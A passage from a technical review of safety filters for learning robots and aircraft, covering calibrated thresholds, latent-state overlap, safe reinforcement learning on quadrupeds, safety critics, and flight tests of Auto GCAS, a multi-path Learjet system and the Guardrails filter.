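2. Sort the 50 probabilities.
3. Set the threshold at about the sixth lowest, so that the filter would have missed only about one in ten of these spills.

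If a new spill happens under the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that its predicted probability falls below the threshold is therefore at most 6/51, or about 12%. This bound holds however bad the model's predictions are.

The colour-only model had given several real spills a probability of about 2%, so its filter had to reject anything above 2%. For the other model, the threshold was 24%. Each filter then ran 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

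| Model | Full bottle: filter allowed pouring | Empty bottle: filter allowed pouring |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour images and additional sensor data | 14% | 60% |

Calibration brought both filters close to the target false-safe rate of 12% for the full bottle, but the filter with the poorer model got there by raising more false alarms. It stopped the arm 82% of the time when the bottle was empty and there was nothing to spill.

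### How many safe actions a latent forces a filter to refuse

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many of these false alarms come from the latent. Suppose a car's latent contains its speed but not its distance from the wall. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s, one 30 m from the wall and the other 100 m from it, then have the same latent. If the proposed action for each is to hold its speed, the filter has to accept both actions or refuse both, although only the first car is in danger. A better classifier cannot fix this, because it receives the same input for both cars.

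In real recordings, two latents are almost never exactly equal, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and similar actions into cells. They label a recorded transition unsafe if the machine's backup policy could not prevent failure after the action. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe transition.

If cell j contains aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ unsafe ones, then

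overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

For example, if 400 out of 1,000 safe transitions are in cells that also contain an unsafe one, the overlap is 0.4.

The overlap is the lowest possible false-alarm rate for a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe transition in the recordings. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe transition (bⱼ ≥ 1). It therefore also refuses the safe transitions in those cells, and their share is the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

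The measure is strict, since a single unsafe transition marks a whole cell as unsafe. It also depends on cell size, because larger cells are more likely to contain both safe and unsafe transitions. It is useful for comparing latents at the same cell size, but a trained classifier can do better than the overlap suggests because it can make different decisions within a cell.

### A maze with a block that the planner's latent omits

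Mootz and colleagues compared three latents in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block sits at a random place. The block is visible in the camera images but cannot be inferred from the ball's position and speed. An action consists of five pushes, and the backup policy is to brake. They call an action a hazard if the ball hits anything during the pushes, or would hit something even if it braked immediately afterwards.

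The filters used the following latents:

- **The planner's latent.** A world model learned to predict the next latent and to infer the pushes, without any safety labels. Its latent has 192 numbers.
- **A jointly trained latent.** The same kind of world model also learned to predict the safety label.
- **A separate safety latent.** A small encoder learned only from the safety labels. Its latent has 20 numbers, four of which are the ball's position and velocity.

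All the encoders received the same images, position and velocity. The researchers trained a small classifier on each latent and calibrated its threshold so that the filter would accept at most 2% of hazards. The recordings came from 3,000 episodes of random pushes.

| Latent | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 0.96–0.97 | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
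| Jointly trained | 0.94–0.96 | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

In this experiment, a latent with no useful information would produce an overlap near 1. The 96,000 training transitions fell into 900 cells, or about 107 per cell. Since 17% of all recorded transitions were hazards, a random mixture would put about 18 hazards in each cell and leave almost no cell without one. Halving or doubling the number of groups of latents changed the overlap, but the safety encoder always had the lowest.

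All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block (third column). Its overall rate was still about 2% because it accepted very few collisions with walls. The calibration limits only the average rate over all hazards.

To confirm that the planner's latent omitted the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair had the same ball and action, but the block was in a different position, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent always classified both scenes the same way, rejecting the action in both scenes for 484 pairs and accepting it in both for 116. The filter on the jointly trained latent classified both scenes correctly in 10% of pairs, and the filter on the safety latent did so in 86%.

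The planner's world model probably left out the block because including it would have done little to reduce the training loss. The block never moves, and the pushes can usually be inferred from the ball's motion alone. Adding safety labels to the training barely helped, but the experiment included only one training run and one weighting of the labels.

### Planning well with a latent that cannot support a filter

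Finally, Mootz and colleagues ran the same planner with each filter over 150 episodes. In 109 of them, the ball could reach the goal without passing the block. The table gives goals reached as a share of those 109 episodes and contacts as a share of all 150:

| Filter | Goals reached | Ended by touching a wall | Ended by touching the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state from the simulator | 74% | 3% | 0% |
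| Planner's latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety latent | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The planner reached 72% of the possible goals using its own latent. When a filter used the same latent, it stopped the ball so often that only 39% of the goals remained within reach. When the filter used the small safety encoder instead, the planner again reached 72% and had far fewer collisions than without a filter. A world model can therefore be good enough for planning but too poor for classifying actions, while a much smaller encoder trained only for classification does well.

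The comparison favours the planner in one respect, because it counts only goals that the block does not separate from the ball, so planning rarely required the block's position. If the ball had to go around the block, a latent state that omits the block would be a poor basis for planning too.

More episodes ended against a wall with the safety encoder than with the filters on the other two latents, partly because those filters often stopped the ball altogether. The 2% guarantee covers random pushes like those in the recordings, not the planner's choices, and it applies to each hazard separately. If a planner proposed ten hazards in an episode and the filter had an independent 2% chance of missing each, the chance of accepting at least one would be 18%.

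The form of the information in a latent matters as well as the amount. The same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when trained on the simulator's full state, compared with 16.1% when trained on the safety latent. The full state contains everything needed to judge an action, so the safety encoder's advantage in this comparison comes from presenting the information in a form that the classifier can use more easily. All these results come from one simulated maze and one world model.

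The safety encoder and its classifier also predict less than a world model does, only whether braking will still prevent a collision after one action and not where the ball will be. A different backup policy or a different kind of failure would require new labels and new training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues) addresses changing definitions of failure with a latent safety filter that lets the user specify what to avoid while the robot is running. The filter takes a world model's latent as input, so it can only avoid things that the latent contains. In the maze, a user could describe the block to such a filter, but the filter still couldn't locate the block from the planner's latent.

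## Trials on physical robots

Trials on physical robots test a model against effects that a simulator may leave out, such as motor delays and slipping feet. The hopping robot ARCHER and the arms with latent safety filters were not learning their tasks during their trials. A legged robot that learns a gait by trial and error is harder to keep safe, because each new version of its policy can make it fall in a new way.

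### A danger zone and a simple model of the body

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained four-legged robots with two policies. A learner policy practises the task, and a recovery policy returns the robot to a balanced stand. The researchers defined a danger zone by hand, using quantities the robot can measure. The simulated robot, a 24 kg Laikago, was in the zone if its body was lower than 0.40 m or higher than 0.55 m, it leaned more than about 15°, or it moved sideways or rolled too fast. It counted as fallen if its body height was below 0.1 m.

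Control passes between the policies as follows:

1. While the learner is in control, the software compares the measured state with the danger zone. If the robot is in the zone, the recovery policy takes over.
2. While the recovery policy is in control, a dynamics model predicts the next w steps, of 0.016 s each, as if the learner were back in control.
3. If no predicted state is in the danger zone, the learner gets control back. Otherwise the recovery policy continues.

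Without the second step, the recovery policy may bring the robot just outside the zone and the learner may push it straight back in.

The dynamics model's 12 variables are the position and orientation of the body and how fast each is changing. The model leaves out the angles and speeds of the 12 leg joints. It is linear, with coefficients that depend on the gait and where the feet are.

This design relies little on the model's accuracy. It uses the model only to determine when a recovery should end, whereas model predictive shielding uses its model to check every proposed action. If the model wrongly predicts that the learner will stay out of the danger zone, the robot soon re-enters the zone, the software detects this, and the recovery policy takes over again. Such a false-safe error causes a fall only if the new recovery attempt fails. A false alarm prolongs the recovery and gives the learner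 less practice.

### Falls with a longer look-ahead

In the catwalk task, the simulated robot earned reward for walking with its left and right feet close together, which makes it easy to tip over. Yang and colleagues varied the look-ahead w, and in separate runs they tightened the danger zone's limits on sideways speed and roll rate. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Danger zone | Look-ahead | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
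|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Standard | 5 steps (0.08 s) | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| Standard | 10 steps (0.16 s) | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Standard | 15 steps (0.24 s) | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| Standard | 20 steps (0.32 s) | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Speed limits cut by a quarter | 10 steps | 313 | 141,488 | 1,525 |
| Speed limits cut by half | 10 steps | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |

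The number of falls in 13,600 training attempts dropped from 551 (4.1%) with no look-ahead to 204 (1.5%) with a look-ahead of 20 steps. A look-ahead of 5 steps made no difference, perhaps because a stumble takes longer than 0.08 s to develop. Going from no look-ahead to 10 steps cut falls by 39% and raised the use of the recovery policy by only 9%. Going from 10 to 20 steps cut falls by another 39% but raised the use of the recovery policy by 67%. The average reward decreased slightly, by less than the variation between runs.

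The recovery policy would also prevent falls if it had control more of the time, so fewer falls alone don't show that the predictions were useful. As the last row of the table shows, halving the speed limits triggered the recovery policy more often than the 20-step look-ahead did, yet the robot fell more often and earned less than half as much reward. The model's predictions therefore seem to have led to extra interventions at times when they helped. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of falls varied a lot between runs with the halved limits.

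The experiment shows that a 12-variable model can usefully predict a third of a second of walking. Because the model was equally coarse in every run, the experiment doesn't show how much worse the model could be and still be useful. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the effect of model error, but it applies to how badly a machine with linear dynamics follows a chosen path, not to the look-ahead or to how often the machine falls.

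The model could not make up for a poor recovery policy either. With the standard 10-step look-ahead, the robot fell in 9.5% of attempts at pacing, a gait in which the two legs on one side move together. Yang and colleagues attribute the falls to the recovery policy's different gait, which made the robot wobble each time the policy took over.

### Safety critics

An agent can also learn to predict failure without a dynamics model by using a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the probability of a future failure from the current state and a proposed action. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield used a critic to estimate the risk of failure beyond the end of its simulated paths, but a critic can also check safety without simulated paths.

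Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train the critic Q on recorded steps. Its target is 1 if the state s is a failure. Otherwise the target is

γ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there and γ is a discount factor. Over many updates, the warning spreads backwards from failures to the states and actions that lead to them. The filter rejects an action if its value is above a threshold.

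If failure is certain k steps ahead, the critic's value is γᵏ. The car that enters an unsafe state at 20 m/s may hit the wall 34 steps of 0.1 s later. The value of that state is 0.71 with γ = 0.99 but 0.03 with γ = 0.9, so with the smaller γ, a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would accept the state even though a crash is unavoidable. A larger γ gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that if γ is too large, the critic gives high values to so many states that it hardly separates safe ones from unsafe ones.

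The critic's estimate also depends on which policy acts after the proposed action. If most of the recordings come from a reckless policy, even a careful action looks dangerous, because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent runs in which it was already filtering the actions. The agent first trains where failures do little harm, then learns a harder task with the filter on. In simulation, a small four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 m/s, then at 0.4 m/s. While learning the faster speed, it fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as without a critic.

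Recovery RL adds a separate recovery policy, which takes over when the critic's value is too high. The agent first trains the critic and the recovery policy on recordings of failures that people set up, for example by steering a robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task of pulling one block from a group without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

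One version of Recovery RL also uses a learned dynamics model, but differently from the quadruped study. The critic flags dangerous actions, and when it does, MPC uses the model to choose actions with low predicted risk. In the block-pulling tasks, this version did much better than a recovery policy without a model. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

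Recovery RL tested its method on a da Vinci research robot, a surgical system with delicate, cable-driven arms that are hard to position precisely. The robot had to learn from overhead camera images to move the tip of an arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacle. Over three runs per method, the ratio of successes to collisions was about three times as high as with the next best method. This ratio can rise through more successes as well as fewer collisions, so it does not show how often the robot collided.

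In most of Thananjeyan and colleagues' simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened. They conclude that the critic had predicted these failures but the recovery policy could not prevent them. Some of the critic's warnings may also have come too late, when the state was already unsafe and no policy could have prevented the failure. Counting failures by which policy was in control does not show whether the warning was late or the recovery policy was weak.

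### The quadruped with a critic, and on a real floor

Yang and colleagues also ran Recovery RL on the simulated catwalk task. The robot fell 603 times, used the recovery policy 485,633 times and earned a reward of 894. The critic therefore raised many false alarms and still missed many falls.

This result is weaker evidence for dynamics models than it looks. Using the hand-set danger zone alone, with no look-ahead, led to 551 falls and 106,280 uses of the recovery policy, so most of the reduction in recoveries did not come from the model. Yang and colleagues had also pretrained the critic on data from a policy that tried to fall as often as possible, an extreme case of the reckless data that Srinivasan and colleagues warn about. A critic trained on more ordinary walking might have done better.

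The hardware trials used a 12.7 kg Unitree A1, and the danger zone was adjusted by watching the real robot under a random policy. In the 4,000 steps of data for the first catwalk update, the recovery policy was in control for 6.8% of the steps, compared with 75.6% under Recovery RL. The robot did not fall with either method, so these figures measure how much practice the learner got rather than how safe each method was.

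The robot learned three tasks on hardware:

| Task | Training time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 min | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | Feet 41% closer together than normal |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 min | Fewer than 5 | Up to four jumps in a row, compared with two before |

The first two policies learned from scratch on the robot, and the third started from a policy trained in simulation. In the efficient walking task, the share of steps taken by the recovery policy fell from 20% to almost zero as the learner improved. In the balancing task, it fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%.

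The look-ahead was zero in all the hardware trials because the robot had too little computing power to run the predictions in time. Once the recovery policy took over, it kept control for one second. The trials therefore show that a hand-set danger zone and a good recovery policy can protect a learning robot. Only the simulations tested the dynamics model's predictions of safety.

In simulation and on hardware, the learner chose the step rhythm and foot positions, and an MPC controller computed the motor torques 250 times a second using the same 12-variable model as the safety check. The model therefore had to be good enough for MPC, and the study can't show that checking safety would have worked with a worse one. If anything, the look-ahead was more demanding per prediction, because MPC could correct its plan after 0.004 s, while the look-ahead had to be right for up to 0.32 s without new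 measurements.

### Earlier transfers from simulation

Two other projects trained policies in an inaccurate simulator and then limited the damage when moving to a new setting. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained a task policy, a protective policy that keeps the robot upright, and a network that estimates how safe it is to take one step with the task policy and then switch to the protective one. In the new setting, the robot starts with only the protective policy, then uses the task policy in increasingly risky states. The procedure ends after at most two falls.

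Yu and colleagues moved their policies to another simulator, or to altered conditions in the same one, but never to a physical robot. One of their measurements bears on whether safe behaviour can be learned with a less accurate simulator than the task requires. For three robots, the protective policies, trained to stay upright, kept 94–99% of their training reward in the new simulator, while the task policies, trained to run, kept only 14–39%. The protective policies had an easier job, since standing still earned them most of their reward, and Yu and colleagues note that safe behaviour may not transfer better in other kinds of task. They also did not test the classification of states in this comparison, only the policies.

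Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) tested *SafeAPT* on a physical robot arm that had to hit an ice hockey puck to a target without sending it too close to the edge of the table. The simulator did not have the real friction value, so they prepared a large collection of shots and scored each by its worst result over a range of friction values. After each shot on the real table, the robot used the outcome to correct the simulator's safety scores for the other shots. It played only shots whose corrected scores were still safe after a deduction for uncertainty.

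With the full method, the puck never crossed the limit in eight experiments of 15 shots each. When the robot used the simulator's scores without correcting them, the puck crossed the limit 4.4 times per experiment on average, even though those scores were calculated for the worst friction in the range. When the robot corrected the scores but had prepared its shots for a single friction value, the average was 3.0. The simulator was thus too coarse to classify shots by itself, but good enough to start from and correct with a few real shots.

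### A race car with a cautious policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy from a simulator with a model learned on the real machine. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious prior policy that performs poorly but should be safe in reality, and keeps it as a backup. As the agent gathers data, it trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the machine's behaviour and uses their disagreement, σ, to measure uncertainty.

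The designer sets a budget d for the total safety cost of a run. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, and accepts the action only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

Here t is the number of steps taken, and Q(s, a) is the predicted discounted cost of taking action a and then following the prior policy, with λσ added to the cost of each predicted step. If the total reaches the budget, the prior policy acts instead.

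Suppose the budget is 10, the run has cost 2 so far, and the model predicts a further cost of 3, all after discounting. If the penalties for uncertainty add up to 4, the total is 9 and the task policy may act. If they add up to 6, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over. As the networks learn more about that part of the track, the penalties shrink and the task policy can go further.

Wendl and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the expected cost within the budget with high probability. The proof requires a λ large enough to cover the model's error, an uncertainty estimate that bounds that error, and a prior policy that is safe on the real machine. A coarse simulator cannot confirm the last condition. In their simulated tests, they trained the prior policy on many versions of the dynamics and made it avoid actions whose outcomes varied across these versions. For one test, they trained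 it on a car model that left out the forces between tyres and ground, then switched to a model that included them. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout.

The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car with 60 control steps a second and delays in its motors and position measurements. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER then continued learning on the real car. After training, the car earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and it met the safety constraint throughout learning. These results are averages over five runs.

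They then trained a new prior policy on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car instead of in the simulator. Starting from this policy, SOOPER again improved the reward and met the constraint.

The car could meet the constraint and still touch a tyre. The cost of a collision depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch uses little of the budget and a fast crash uses a lot. The budget also limits only the expected total cost. Wendl and colleagues do not report how many collisions occurred.

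The task policy also trained on runs simulated with the learned model. Each run ended as soon as the safety check would have switched control to the prior policy. The task policy then received a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have collected from there, so it learned to avoid takeovers whenever it could safely do better. In simulation experiments, removing this early ending left the agent with high safety costs on two tasks, including the race car.

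SOOPER therefore uses its two models differently. The simulator only has to produce a backup policy that is safe on the real car. That policy can be slow, since data from the car can be used to improve performance. The learned model has to support both the safety check and policy optimisation, so the trials can't show whether the safety check or policy optimisation needs a more accurate model. Wendl and colleagues also did not vary the simulator's error in the trials on the real car, so it is unknown how inaccurate the simulator could have been before the backup policy became unsafe.

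## Flight tests and aircraft in service

Some aircraft have a safety filter that supervises a human pilot instead of a learning agent. These filters provide evidence about whether a model can support a safety check, but not about how an agent learns under one. Unlike the robots in most trials, these aircraft carry people, and one of the filters has been in service since 2014.

### One recovery manoeuvre, predicted continuously

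The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has a single backup policy. It rolls the jet until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, describes the cycle:

1. The software predicts the path the jet would follow if the recovery started now.
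2. It compares this path with a stored map of ground heights, raised by a safety buffer.
3. If the path stays above the buffer, the pilot keeps control. Otherwise the autopilot flies the recovery until the jet is climbing clear of the terrain.

The model only has to predict the recovery manoeuvre, not what the pilot will do next, so the developers could use a simplified model in place of the F-16's full equations of motion. They tuned it with an optimisation program that minimised the root-mean-square difference between its predicted paths and those of a detailed simulation at a range of flight conditions. To allow for the remaining uncertainty, they made the system assume that the recovery will start 0.5 s late.

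Engineers can also fit such a model to flight data. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, a guide to a similar system called openGCAS, recommends recording many recoveries in a simulator or in flight, fitting the model to some of them and checking it on the rest. The same autopilot should fly both the recorded recoveries and the real ones, so that the model captures its behavior.

NASA researchers built a related system for a small drone and concluded that it didn't need a full simulation, because a few simple test flights could supply the parameters. They set the height of the buffer with the formula

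buffer = N + √(D² + P²)

where N allows for navigation error, D for errors in the terrain map and P for errors in the predicted path. Suppose N is 20 ft and D is 98 ft, the largest vertical error that the specification of a common military terrain map permits. A path error of 100 ft then requires a buffer of 160 ft. Halving the path error lowers the buffer only to 130 ft, because the map error now dominates, while tripling it raises the buffer to 336 ft. A better model is therefore worth little once its error is well below the map's. Gahan was less confident in simple models, pointing out that the drone's predicted paths were not always accurate enough.

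### How false alarms shaped the design

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, so a system that intervened whenever the ground was close would be useless to them. The same priorities explain why openGCAS blocks its own recovery when it detects a faulty attitude sensor, since a recovery based on wrong data could crash an aircraft that was in no danger.

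Taking control automatically helps to avoid false alarms, because the system can act later than one that only warns the pilot. A warning system has to allow time for the pilot to react. The US Navy's version assumes 1.3 s, in which a jet at 400 knots covers about 270 m. In flight tests of Auto GCAS, fighter pilots rarely considered a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 s to spare.

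Engineers could make up for a coarser model with a larger buffer, but the system would then interrupt ordinary low flying, which limits how coarse the model can be. The Swedish Air Force often flies its Gripen fighters close to the ground, so it has been trying to reduce the buffer in its own system. Gahan quotes the F-16 developers as saying that the choice of model balanced protection, nuisance and complexity.

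### The May 2016 rescue and the count of lives saved

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, flying another jet, called three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 ft above the ground. According to Airman Magazine, the jet was less than four seconds from impact. The instructor learned only from the cockpit recording that the system, not the student, had flown the recovery.

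The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system, which has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to AFRL's latest count in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week (2026), and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s.

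The count of saves has no control group, since nobody flew a matched set of F-16s without the system. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have hit the ground. This is easy when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive, but harder when the pilot is awake and might have pulled up a moment later. One rough baseline is a 2016 Air Force forecast, based on past accident rates, that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The number of pilots saved has already passed that forecast, and the number of aircraft saved is approaching it.

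The count also leaves out false alarms and crashes that the system failed to prevent. Nor does a list of saves include the flying hours needed to work out a rate. Pete Mapes, the Air Force doctor and pilot whose review revived the programme in 2003, complained of the same gap in an earlier accident study and had to look up the hours himself. The test programme is better evidence of reliability, with 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights and no failures. If those recoveries were typical of service, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.2%, but the engineers chose the test conditions.

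### A Learjet with five ways out

A fighter can pull up sharply over almost any terrain, but a transport aircraft or bomber may be unable to climb over a mountain ahead and may have to turn instead. In September 2018, a team from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet with a system that predicted five escape paths: a straight climb, a climbing turn to either side and a steep level turn to either side. The system computed each path 30 s ahead and updated the predictions up to 12.5 times a second. It took over only when all five paths would have brought the aircraft to 200 ft or less above the terrain, and then flew the path that had stayed clear the longest.

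The Learjet's model was more detailed than the F-16's simplified one. It covered movement and rotation in all three dimensions. The software used the same control rules to predict a path and to fly it. The model's known weak point was the engine, because it took thrust from a small table of values for two altitudes and three speeds and interpolated the rest.

To measure accuracy, the team started each escape by hand in 120 different conditions and recorded the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths:

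| Largest error within 30 s | Rating | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 ft | Satisfactory | 0 |
| 100 to 300 ft | Acceptable | 3 |
| Over 300 ft | Marginal | 117 |

The errors ranged from 172 ft to 6,568 ft. In 54 runs, the aircraft climbed or turned less well than predicted, which can make an unsafe state look safe. In 44 runs it did better than predicted, which can cause false alarms, and in the other 22 the effect would have depended on the terrain.

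Gahan suspected three causes. The aircraft drifted downwind of its predicted path in 88% of the runs, although the model was supposed to allow for wind. The model also left out an automatic trim function, which the team discovered only after test flights had begun. The third possible cause was the engine model, but the team did not investigate how much it contributed.

In the collision tests, the Learjet flew through open air while the software placed a stored virtual mountain in its path. The system avoided the mountain in every test at 12.5 updates a second, but the aircraft flew into it in some runs at 6.25 and about 1.6 updates a second. The plan had 18 combinations of altitude, speed and approach for each update rate, all using the same mountain. With so few tests, a failure rate of 15% could have gone unnoticed at the fastest rate.

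The pilots also flew by hand near real mountains, with the system running but disconnected from the controls, and saw no false alarms. *Project Have MEDUSA* (Gahan, Gotwald and colleagues, 2019) rated the system as marginal overall but concluded that the tests demonstrated the usefulness of several escape paths.

### What frequent rechecking can and cannot repair

Each new prediction starts from the aircraft's measured position and speed, so the previous prediction's error does not carry over. In one run, the error reached 754 ft after 30 s but stayed below 300 ft for the first 13 s. At 12.5 updates a second, predictions of at most 16 s were enough for the Learjet to avoid the mountain, so the larger errors later in each prediction had little effect. At the slowest update rate, avoiding the mountain required predictions of 30 s or more.

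Frequent checks also reduce the delay before a recovery starts. At 270 knots, the Learjet flies 36 ft between checks at the fastest rate and about 290 ft at the slowest. Because the system kept checking all five paths during an escape, it could switch to a better one if the first turned out badly.

But rechecking cannot remove an error that every prediction repeats, such as the overestimated brakes in the car example. If the Learjet's model overestimates how well the aircraft climbs, each check will show that the climb is still possible until it no longer is. Switching paths may not help then, because the system waits until the last path is about to become unusable.

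Only the buffer protects against this kind of error. If the model predicts a climb at 8° and the aircraft manages 7° at 270 knots, the aircraft will be about 126 ft too low after 16 s and 236 ft too low after 30 s. A 200 ft buffer covers only the 16 s case. Rechecking can't correct the terrain map either. The map stored heights at points about 295 ft apart, so the software could miss a peak between two points however often it rechecked.

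### Guardrails on a modified F-16

Auto GCAS and the Learjet system take full control from the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a filter that gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup policy. The team tested it on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test new flight software. A human pilot flew the jet in these tests, although an AI program can also fly it.

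The filter had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 ft, hold its load factor (the g-force on the pilot) between 0.2 and 4 g, and stop it from crossing a geofence (a virtual boundary).

The model treats the jet as a point mass with eight variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor. It assumes that the jet always flies exactly where its nose points, and it ignores wind and changes in airspeed. The control surfaces and their actuators appear only as a simple lag. If the software commands a load factor u, the actual load factor N follows it according to

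Ṅ = (u − N)/τ

where τ is a time constant. Roll rate follows its command in the same way.

The backup policy is a 180° turn at constant altitude, which takes the jet away from the fence without breaking the altitude limits. At speed V and bank angle φ, the turn has a radius of

R = V²/(g tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60°, the radius is about 2.4 km, so the filter has to act long before the jet reaches the fence.

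To measure how close the jet is to losing this escape, Guardrails uses the backup-set method. The designer first picks a small set of states in which the backup policy is known to keep the jet safe indefinitely. For Guardrails, these are the states in which the jet has completed its turn. Let h(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest limit, and let h_b(x) be positive inside the small set and negative outside. The software simulates the backup policy for T seconds, giving predicted states x_t, and calculates

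H(x) = min{ h_b(x_T), smallest h(x_t) for t from 0 to T }

If H is zero or more, the turn will stay within every limit and end in the small set. H therefore works like a safety value for one fixed policy.

The filter then sends the jet the command

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βH)

and sets λ to 1 if H is negative. The constant β determines how suddenly the backup policy takes over. Suppose H measures the seconds left before the turn would reach the fence, and β is 0.5 per second. The pilot's command then has a weight of 92% at 5 s, 39% at 1 s and zero at the boundary, where the backup policy has full control. Since the backup policy keeps the modelled jet inside the safe set from there, the pilot cannot push it out.

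A standard filter with a control barrier function would also need the gradient of H, which means calculating how a small change in each variable alters the whole simulated turn. Blending avoids this calculation, but it reduces the pilot's control earlier than necessary. Guardrails became active well before the jet reached the altitude floor. When the pilot kept flying towards the floor, the jet bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup policy. Giving the backup policy a larger share of control near the floor would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

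### The limit that the model missed

Guardrails completed all 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024. The pilot tried to break the limits, in one case repeatedly over ten minutes. The jet never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits, but the measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g in several tests.

Singletary and colleagues trace this to the simple lag in the model. In the equation for N, the load factor approaches the commanded value without passing it, so the designers only capped the command at 4 g. The real actuators are more complicated, and the load factor overshot. Setting the cap slightly lower to leave a margin would have prevented this, as would a more detailed actuator model.

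The same error hardly affected the other limits, because altitude and position change much more slowly than load factor. An overshoot of 0.3 g for half a second changes the jet's vertical speed by only about 1.5 m/s. So on the same flight, a model can be accurate enough for one limit but too coarse for another.

Omitting airspeed from the model was more serious, because the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests and the model could not predict this. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air. They also argue that the theorems on reduced-order models could provide practical guarantees for the full aircraft, but they do not calculate the tracking-error bound that these guarantees would need.

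### A narrow task for the model

The model in Auto GCAS can support a safety check but not the pilot's task, because it covers only one roll and one pull-up and can't be used to plan a mission or train a policy to fly one. It is limited more in scope than in accuracy. The developers fitted it closely to that manoeuvre, for an aircraft that engineers had measured for decades, and the ground the aircraft has to avoid doesn't move. A robot among people has no stored map of where they will be, and a newly built robot has no comparable record of measurements.

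None of these programmes deliberately made the model worse to find out when the check would fail. The Learjet team varied the update rate and the Guardrails team varied the limits, but neither changed its model.

Human pilots also test a filter less severely than a learning agent does, because the agent tends to seek out states that the filter misclassifies. Most pilots stay far from the ground when they can, so an F-16 may fly for years without needing a recovery, and a gap in the safety check could go unnoticed for that long. The pilot who attacked the Guardrails limits tested the filter harder, but only for minutes at a time, while a learning agent may try millions of actions.
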